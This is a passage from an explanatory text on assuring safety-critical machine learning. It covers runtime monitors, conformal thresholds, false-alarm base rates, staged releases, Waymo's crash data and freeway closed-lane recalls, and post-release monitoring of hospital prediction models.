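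A domain check compares measured conditions with the maker's limits, so it could stop the car from driving itself in China. Its rules are simple enough for engineers to verify, but it can check only what the sensors measure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a domain check built for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The check rejected images taken from outside a defined approach path. The limits also required clear daylight, but the dataset had no weather records, so the check could not test for fog.

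A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each input with the training data. It may catch the rare sign as well as faults such as a blurred lens or a temperature reading in Fahrenheit where the software expects Celsius.

An uncertainty estimate usually comes from the model itself. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that the probability a classifier gives its top answer tends to be lower when the answer is wrong or the input is unfamiliar. Checking for low probabilities may therefore reveal something the model failed to learn, but not when the model is confidently wrong. High uncertainty also does not always mean that the model failed to learn. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty caused by a lack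 of data, which more data would reduce, from uncertainty caused by chance, as in a coin toss, which no amount of data can remove.

Rule checks on outputs can catch errors that a system makes with high confidence, but they miss wrong answers that break no rule. For example, a check can flag a pedestrian who vanishes between two camera frames, or a proposed drug that interacts harmfully with one the patient already takes.

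The system can also compare its predictions with what actually happens. A car that predicts a cyclist's position one second ahead can measure the error a second later. This detects errors whatever their cause, but too late to change the decision that relied on the prediction. For a hospital model, the outcome may take hours to appear, and treatment may have changed it.

### Calculating how unfamiliar an input is

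Many detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data while allowing for how that data varies. The developers run the training inputs through the model and record its features, the numbers in one of its last layers. They calculate the mean μ of these features and their covariance Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. A new input with features z then has the distance D, where

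D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

For a classifier, the usual method calculates the distance to the mean of each category and takes the smallest.

Suppose there are only two features, brightness and contrast, and that bright training images usually have high contrast, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. If a new image lies a standard deviations from the mean in brightness and b in contrast, the formula becomes

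D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

An image two standard deviations above average in both brightness and contrast has a distance of about 2.1. An image taken in daytime fog might be two standard deviations above average in brightness and two below in contrast, for a distance of 8.9. A monitor that checked each measure separately would treat the two images alike, because neither value is extreme on its own.

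*SEVI* (2026) reports a similar gap for a robot working with a USB cable. The distance averaged about 1.2 on familiar runs and exceeded 8.5 when the experimenters added distracting objects or changed the cable. Choosing an alarm threshold would also require knowing how much the familiar runs varied around their average. The distance alone doesn't show whether the robot would have failed.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

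Conformal prediction is a way to set such a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming that the data follow a particular curve. The developers collect n calibration cases that they did not use for training, give each a score and sort the scores. To limit the error rate to α, they take the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new case will then exceed that score with a probability of at most α.

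Suppose a car predicts where each pedestrian will be in one second, and the score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. With 999 recorded pedestrians and α = 5%, k is 950. If the 950th smallest score is 0.8 metres, a circle of that radius around the next pedestrian's predicted position will contain the actual position with at least 95% probability.

The proof needs only one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, and only 50 of them are above 950. But if the recordings show pedestrians in daylight and the car now drives at night, the new case is not exchangeable with the old ones and the guarantee no longer holds. Successive positions of one pedestrian aren't exchangeable with those of 999 different people either.

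Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average. If children make up a tenth of pedestrians, the circle could contain 99% of adults and only 59% of children. Strict limits also require a lot of data. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, developers need at least 9,999 calibration cases, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies conformal prediction to systems in operation. Developers can also use the method to set the threshold for a Mahalanobis distance. The calibration cases are then all familiar inputs, so the method limits false alarms on those inputs but does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any minimum share of unfamiliar ones.

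### Acting, checking and falling back

An alarm is useful only if something safer can take over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller drives the car or flies the drone while a monitor checks whether its proposed actions are still acceptable. If they aren't, a simple, verified controller takes over and brakes, hovers or slows down. The monitor can instead leave the learned controller in charge and block or modify a single action, which engineers call shielding.

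The appeal for an assessor is that nobody has to verify the learned controller completely. Suppose it would cause a crash once in 100,000 hours, the monitor catches 95% of these failures in time, and the fallback then prevents the crash in 99% of cases. The remaining crash rate is

10^-5 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 6 × 10^-7 per hour

or about 17 times lower. However, the fallback can cause crashes too. If the monitor triggers one needless emergency stop every 100 hours, and one such stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, that adds 10^-5 crashes per hour, as many as the learned controller would have caused without a monitor.

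The monitor also needs information that the learned component's errors haven't affected. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the perception software omits a pedestrian, later reasoning can be logically correct but based on a false description of the scene. A monitor that relies on the same list of road users would approve the car's path. They add that some safety properties can't be monitored because they depend on hidden physical states or future events, or take too long to calculate.

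### Whether there is enough time

A fallback has to finish before the harm occurs. If a car's camera takes ten images a second and the monitor waits for three bad images in a row, detection takes 0.3 seconds. If deciding takes another 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the total delay is 0.6 seconds. The earlier formula for stopping distance then gives 22.1 metres for a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes at 7 m/s².

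A car whose sensors detect obstacles 30 metres ahead cannot stop in time at 80 km/h, even if the monitor raises the alarm instantly, because braking alone takes 35 metres. If the monitor takes 0.6 seconds to raise the alarm, the highest speed at which the car can stop in time is about 60 km/h. The maker should therefore include the monitor's delay when setting the speed limit in the operational design domain.

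Waiting for more images reduces false alarms, but at 50 km/h the vehicle travels another 1.4 metres for each image. If each image had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur one time in a million. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, however, so the improvement is much smaller.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that monitors built on reasoning models failed silently when they had too little room to finish their answers, because the software assigned a default score to the cut-off responses. Engineers should treat an unfinished check as an alarm.

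Sometimes a system has no safe fallback. A car can't safely stop on a railway crossing, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the last resort, as with today's autopilots, according to *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022). The paper describes a robotic copilot that takes over when smoke fills the cockpit and may then have to handle contradictory sensor readings without an orderly handover to the human pilot.

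An alarm does not help in such a situation, so the assessor should give the monitor no credit there. The maker can try to keep the system out of such situations, for example by having the car wait before a crossing until the far side is clear. Otherwise the learned component has to meet the required failure rate by itself, and showing that it does takes the amount of testing that the monitor was meant to avoid.

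### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95% of dangerous inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. A million inputs then include 100 dangerous ones, of which it catches 95. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 safe inputs. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If a car checks one input per second and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it gets a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Passengers would not accept an emergency stop that often, and anyone reviewing the alarms would probably soon stop taking them seriously.

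Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. If the monitor's scores for safe and dangerous inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, the figures above determine what happens at other thresholds:

| False alarms on safe inputs | Dangers missed, out of 100 | False alarms per million inputs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
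| 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 37% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Ellis and colleagues note that a needless stop is probably less harmful than hitting a pedestrian. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the 1% threshold is the best of the four. If it is only 100 times as bad, 0.1% is best, and the 1% threshold is slightly worse than having no monitor, because its 9,999 needless stops do more harm than the 95 dangers it averts would have done. Designers can ease this trade-off by using a milder response to weak alarms, such as slowing down a little.

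Published scores often hide this problem. Under the same bell curves, the monitor has an AUROC of about 0.997, which looks nearly perfect because AUROC does not depend on how rare the dangers are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends using the area under the precision-recall curve instead when unfamiliar inputs are rare, which reflects the share of alarms that are right.

### How detectors performed on realistic changes

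In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors of unfamiliar inputs on image collections with natural differences, such as a new camera or hospital. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unfamiliar inputs caught and the share of familiar inputs accepted, so random guessing scores 0.5.

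| What changed | Best detector's balanced accuracy | Model's accuracy on familiar images | On unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, such as grass or water | 0.90 | 94% | 24–27% |
| Location of wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 91% | 31% |
| Type of camera | 0.89 | 39% | 5% |
| Hospital and equipment, for polyp images | 0.75 | 87% | 33–74% |
| Style, such as drawings | 0.61 | 40% | 11–30% |

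No detector was best on every collection. One that measures how far an image is from the nearest training example scored 0.89 on the wildlife cameras but 0.54 on the change of style. The table shows the best detector for each collection, so a developer who had to choose one beforehand would probably get lower scores. A score of 0.9 is far too low for spotting one dangerous image in 10,000, but it is still useful for detecting a lasting change, such as a new camera, because the monitor can combine its results over many images.

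Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues also used the alarms to estimate the model's accuracy without labels. They estimated the share of unfamiliar inputs by correcting the alarm rate for the detector's known errors, as in the earlier example of the automatic judge. They then averaged the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, weighting each by its share. The result was typically wrong by 1 to 10 percentage points. The least reliable figure in the calculation is the accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, because it depends on what has changed. For example, when a fifth of polyp images come from a new source, overall accuracy would be 84% if the model does as well on them as on the easiest unfamiliar collection, and 76% if it does as badly as on the hardest.

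Dario and colleagues measured monitors by whether they reject the model's errors. Their runway detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The domain check tested the aircraft's position and angle. The detector of unfamiliar inputs flagged extreme values of brightness, colour saturation and two other image properties. A further monitor recorded which internal features went with correct detections in training, and rejected results whose features fell outside those ranges. Their published figures imply the following:

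| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain check | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model's internal features | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the errors but also 39% of correct results, so the images they accepted were only slightly safer than the full set. The domain check and the detector of unfamiliar inputs did little better than rejecting images at random. Dario and colleagues deliberately used a simple detector, so better ones may exist. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

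Under the heaviest artificial noise, the model failed on 82% of images. The detector of unfamiliar inputs rejected all of them, while the monitor of internal features caught only about 6% of the errors.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such methods do not directly test whether an input is unfamiliar. Uncertainty estimates show whether the model is uncertain between the labels it knows, and feature distances show whether its internal response is unusual, but an unfamiliar input may cause neither. For example, a model that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat, because nothing in its training required features that separate aeroplanes from animals.

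In one study, a model trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the model's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. In tests with 14 larger models, uncertainty thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Adding a category for "anything else" helped only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later.

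A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also raise false alarms by rejecting inputs that the model gets right. With the lightest noise, the runway model was still right on 68% of images, but the detector rejected nearly every image. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that developers should often train a model to cope with such changes instead of flagging them.

One reply is that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. The assessor's evidence comes from familiar inputs, so rejecting unfamiliar ones keeps the system within the conditions that the tests covered. This argument is persuasive if rejection causes little disruption, as when a doctor has to read one more scan, but less so if rejection triggers an emergency stop.

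Another approach is to predict errors directly. In *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) trained a simple model on artificially altered images to estimate the size of the main model's error, then tested it on natural changes. On polyp images, it predicted the overlap between the main model's outline and the true one with an average error of 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is promising, but they present the work as a feasibility study.

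### What theory rules out

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in several settings no method can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that this can be true even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of training examples, and the examples don't determine which one is correct.

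Both papers also describe conditions under which detection is possible. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject all others. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. For images, filling that region could take an enormous number of examples.

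Detectors can still be useful, but the theorems mean that their reliability depends on an assumption about inputs nobody has seen. The assumption is plausible for an elephant on the motorway but much harder to defend for a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, who may look very much like the pedestrians in the training data.

### Testing the monitor

Developers who add a monitor because they lack representative tests for a system also need representative tests for the monitor. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues accept that monitors need testing but argue that they are easier to test than the system, since a monitor's output is only yes or no and developers can make unfamiliar inputs by altering familiar ones. They also acknowledge that suitable test sets are lacking for many other properties, such as whether a system treats patients fairly.

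Later results suggest that altered inputs are a weak substitute. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues found that the best threshold for one type and severity of change did not necessarily suit others. In the runway experiment, the detector of unfamiliar inputs rejected every error under medium defocus blur but only about 16% under medium frosted blur, so testing only with defocus blur would have made the detector seem far more reliable than it was.

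False alarms depend on the test data too. Leong studied monitors that compare a safety classifier's recent scores with its past ones. A safety classifier is a model that flags harmful requests. One common statistical test raised 5.4 times as many false alarms with the mixed traffic of a real service, unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. A developer can usually do this recalibration after release, when ordinary traffic is plentiful.

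The share of dangers that a monitor catches is harder to establish. The monitor may only need to catch 95% of failures, and, as with a simulator, 59 cases without a miss are enough to show that. But those cases must resemble the dangers the system will meet, which are often the ones nobody could collect. An assessor can reasonably credit the monitor with catching the kinds of changes it has been tested on, but should assume that it catches nothing else.

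Logs from real use can fill some of the gaps if they record both needless alarms and missed dangers. This distinction also mattered in Salako and Muhammad's reliability analysis. Missed dangers are among the inputs the monitor accepted, so someone has to check a sample of those as well. In the example with 1 dangerous input in 10,000, a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 accepted inputs, on average, to find one miss.

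## Releasing in stages and learning from use

Some failures appear only once the public uses a system, however carefully its developers have tested it. A staged release limits how many people those failures can affect. The developers expand the system's use in steps, taking each one only if the results of the last justify it.

### What each stage can reveal

A developer can start by running the new system unseen beside the existing one, which engineers call shadow mode. Both systems receive the same live inputs, but only the existing system's outputs have any effect, so the new system's mistakes can't hurt anyone. A hospital can calculate a risk score for every patient without showing it to the doctors, and a carmaker can have new software plan a path while a person drives. Shadow mode is good at revealing slow answers, missing data and cases where the two systems disagree. But like a recorded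 drive, it can't show how other people would have reacted to the new system's choices.

In a supervised trial, the system acts and a person can overrule it. The developer sees how other people respond to the system's ordinary decisions, but when the supervisor intervenes, the developer can't see what would have happened otherwise. The monotony of watching a partly automated car can also lead to attention fatigue, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund.

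A limited release removes the supervisor but restricts the users, places or hours. A company might give a new chat assistant to 1% of its users and compare it with the old one over the same week, so that any news event that changes what people ask affects both. If users hold 10 million conversations a day, the new assistant gets 100,000. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations will appear about once a day, but one that happens once in 10 million will take 100 days on average to appear. The rarest failures will therefore usually appear only after the release has expanded.

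California requires such stages for driverless cars. Under rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy ones 500,000. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash give an upper bound of 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, over 30 times the human rate of reported crashes. The requirement can screen out cars that crash often, but a car could meet it and still be much more dangerous than a human driver.

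### How large the next step should be

Suppose a robotaxi service completes a million trips without a serious failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then about 3 per million trips. If the true rate is at that bound, another million trips would bring three failures on average, and ten million would bring thirty. If the next stage is g times as long as the record to date, the expected number of failures at the bound is 3g. A longer record therefore justifies only a proportionally longer next stage.

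A company would presumably stop long before the thirtieth failure. How many failures happen before it stops depends on how quickly it recognises the problem. A service with half a million trips a week and a failure rate at the bound would average 1.5 failures a week, so a company that took four weeks to recognise the problem and stop would have six failures on average.

Bishop and colleagues developed confidence bootstrapping, which bases the size of each step on past results. In Salako and Muhammad's summary, the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the probability of operating without failure over a limited future period, called the "confidence horizon". The developer limits early use accordingly, and safe operation then improves the prediction for the next period.

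A simplified version shows how this works. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is negligible. If it isn't, the system fails with some unknown probability q per trip. After n trips without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next m trips is

(1 − θ) [(1 − q)^n − (1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

The assessor doesn't know q, so the cautious choice is the value that makes this probability largest. If q were very high, the first n trips would probably have included a failure, and if it were very low, the next m probably wouldn't. The worst value lies in between. For long records, the resulting risk depends only on θ and the ratio of m to n:

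| Next stage, after a million failure-free trips | Highest risk of a failure, if θ is 90% | If θ is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 trips | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 1 million trips | 2.6% | 17% |
| 10 million trips | 7.3% | 40% |

An assessor who is 90% confident and accepts a 2.6% risk can let the service double its total number of trips, then double it again if nothing goes wrong. The risk over all future stages cannot exceed the assessor's initial 10% doubt.

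The initial confidence needs the same justification as any other prior, and a "negligible" failure rate must be negligible over all the planned trips. The calculation also assumes that the next trips resemble the earlier ones. If a service adds freeways, the assessor may learn very little about closed freeway lanes from a million trips on city streets, and n is close to zero for that condition.

### Waymo's record on city streets

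Waymo has published the most detailed record of driverless operation. Its safety data, which it updated in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published differences imply the following counts:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
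|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not uncertainty in the human rates. Waymo calculates its own intervals using exact methods for count data. The reductions are far too large to be explained by chance.

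The human rates need more scrutiny. They come from police crash records and estimates of distance driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, so a crash between two human drivers adds two to the human total, while one between a Waymo and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. This matters because the national rate is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

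Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear ones, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

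IIHS independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when the cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, whereas people report perhaps half of their crashes. To make the two comparable, the researchers removed duplicates and judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, they kept 22%. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Sampling error alone gives an interval of roughly 59% to 75%, and the judgements about what people would report add uncertainty.

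Results differed by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. If five of the 64 crashes were in Austin, for example, the interval for that city would run from about 66% fewer to 143% more, which would fit either a large improvement or a serious problem. Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin over 21 million miles, although that is a different measure.

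Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS concluded that the current reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

None of this establishes Waymo's death rate. Showing that its cars matched the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo has driven slightly fewer. With one death, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.75. The national figure also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven much less or not at all. Waymo says that it has too few miles to analyse deaths separately and includes them with serious injuries. The low total for that category is encouraging, but three such crashes could include anywhere from none to three fatal ones.

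The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo (2026) had reported more than 220 million miles through March, so almost a fifth of the total came from the following three months. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to combining versions in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo replies that recent driving makes up most of the mileage and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons. Both the objection and the reply are fair, so the record is good evidence about Waymo's past service but weaker evidence about its next software update.

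### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway trips in November 2025, at first to selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025). The following spring, its cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists one of these incidents on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where the cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

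Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating their software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be in one.

The problem came back, and the next recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the date as 9 November. Sataua reports that the DMV dated an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November. If this was the same incident and the DMV's date is right, the cars did not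 yet have the update. In a separate incident that month, a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over how its cars respond to police directing traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers reported on 30 November that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles and that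 Waymo was still working on a fix for closed lanes.

Waymo's good crash record could not have revealed this problem. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and the company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have counted as crashes anyway. Even a collision would have had little effect on the overall crash rate. If one mile in 10,000 passed through a closed lane, and injury crashes were 100 times as frequent there as in the rest of Waymo's driving, the overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.68 per million miles, still 82% below the human rate. The rate in the closed lanes would be about 18 times the human average.

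Any list of freeway conditions would include roadworks, but closures differ in their signs, cones and layout. Waymo said in its filing that some cars entered closures because the software gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A test with cones and no other hazard could miss that fault.

The 13 entries in spring happened on only three dates, because every car runs the same software and several can enter the same confusing closure. An assessor should therefore count closures rather than cars or miles. If Waymo's cars approach 300 varied closures under supervision and never plan a path into one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one entry per 100 closures. Supervision does little to weaken this test, since the mistake is visible in the planned path before the specialist has to intervene.

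Evidence that a fix works takes time to collect in ordinary service. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. At the same level of use, two weeks without an incident would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 weeks without one would show a tenfold fall. Because incidents cluster, both periods should be longer.

Other rare conditions have caused similar problems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo that encountered an impassable flooded road in April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's software update failed to fix the school-bus problem, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed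 the update.

### Medical prediction after release

A car crash is usually obvious within seconds, but a hospital model's prediction of readmission within 30 days can't be scored until 30 days after the patient leaves, and a prediction of five-year cancer risk can't be scored for five years. Some outcomes never reach the records, for instance because the patient goes to another hospital. By the time a monthly report shows that accuracy has fallen, doctors may have relied on the worse predictions for months.

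Treatment creates a harder problem because it can make correct alarms look false. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 1,000 and prevent 40% of those cases, leaving 180. Only 18% of the alarms now appear correct in the records, although the true figure is 30%. The records would look the same if the share of correct alarms had really fallen to 18% and treatment had no effect. A model retrained on these records may learn that the patients who most need treatment are at low risk.

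If a hospital runs the model silently before release, doctors can't react to its scores and change the outcomes used to test it. After release, the hospital can introduce the model one ward at a time, in random order, and compare wards that have it with wards that don't. It could also withhold some alarms at random, but that is hard to justify if the alarms probably help. A staggered introduction measures whether patients do better, which matters more than whether the alarms look accurate.

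While outcomes are missing, the hospital can test the inputs for drift, a gradual distribution shift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a measurement, such as patients' blood pressure last year and this month. Its statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions,

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each sample at or below x. With 1,000 patients in each sample, a gap of about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 in each, a gap of 0.006 is enough, so a large hospital will detect many changes too small to matter. A hospital that runs one such test a week will also get two or three false alarms a year. And the test can miss a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, as when a new drug makes the same blood pressure less dangerous.

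Once outcomes are known, the hospital can compare the number of cases with the total the model predicted. If the predicted risks for a group add up to 200 cases and 260 occur, chance is a very unlikely explanation, since the standard deviation is at most about 14 cases. The model may have drifted, the patients may have changed or treatment may have worsened. If only 150 occur, better treatment is one possible reason, so staff have to investigate before changing the model.

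The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many predictive models as medical devices, although the law exempts some software that lets a doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They also generally need new authorisation for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

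For planned updates, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again. Guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that the plan describe each change, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. A plan might allow retraining on data from new hospitals if the model still catches 85% of cases in an independent test, but not allow use in children. This is useful because the manufacturer sets the test for an update before seeing the results. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency also encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would monitor performance after release.

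### What a release decision should record

A company that expands a release should be able to show later why it did so. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a safety claim. The top claim might be that a car is acceptably safe on the freeways of one city. Narrower claims support it, such as that the car avoids closed lanes, and each needs its own evidence. An overall crash rate can't replace missing evidence about closed lanes.

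UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, gives assessors a structure for examining the evidence behind such claims, but it does not set an acceptable crash rate for a car. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on safety arguments for AI in road vehicles and extends the existing standards on component faults and on hazards that arise without a fault. Salako and Muhammad also mention Assurance 2.0, an approach that requires assessors to explicitly address defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For a claim about closed lanes, one defeater is that every test closure used the same arrangement of cones.

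The record of a release decision should identify the software version, the conditions it covers, the evidence, the known gaps and the person who accepted them. It should also state how far use may expand, which incidents will stop the expansion and what evidence will allow it to resume. For Waymo's return to freeways in June, a useful record would have stated how many closures, and what kinds, the update was tested on, and how many new entries into closures would trigger another pause. Anyone could then have checked the autumn incidents against that limit.

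Waymo says that it evaluates every candidate release against acceptance criteria and has its safety case independently analysed. It then uses the public crash data to check whether that process worked. The crash data support its decisions about city streets, but the repeated entries into closed lanes are evidence against its decision to resume freeway driving. A company should revise its safety case when it receives such evidence, because otherwise the safety case becomes a justification for a decision already made.

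### The public as the test population

Critics object that a staged release uses the public as test subjects. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but a construction worker behind a row of cones hasn't chosen to be near one and gets little from the service. One reply is that people already live with risks from learner drivers and new car models without agreeing to each one, and that elected governments decide for them what to allow. This works only if the government has the information to decide and can stop the release. California could do so on freeways, but regulators that don't know how far other companies' cars have driven can't judge those companies' crash rates.

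Limiting how many people are exposed to the system is a stronger reply. A developer that starts with simulation and supervised trials, expands slowly and stops quickly will harm fewer people than one that releases to everyone at once. But some people still bear the remaining risk, and the developer should not set the limit alone, because it profits from expanding.

Delaying release also leads to avoidable deaths if the system is safer than what it would replace. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study in which releasing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In June 2026 Waymo estimated that its service was preventing about 13 injury crashes a week. If that is roughly right, suspending the whole service to look for rare faults could lead to more injuries than the faults would.

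This argument depends on evidence that the system is already safer, so it can't justify a first release by itself. It also applies only to the conditions the evidence covers. Waymo's record supports continued driving on city streets, but it provides almost no evidence about the harm from keeping its cars off freeways until they can recognise a closed lane. Suspending only the freeway rides removed the known hazard and left the city service running, so the delay probably did little harm.
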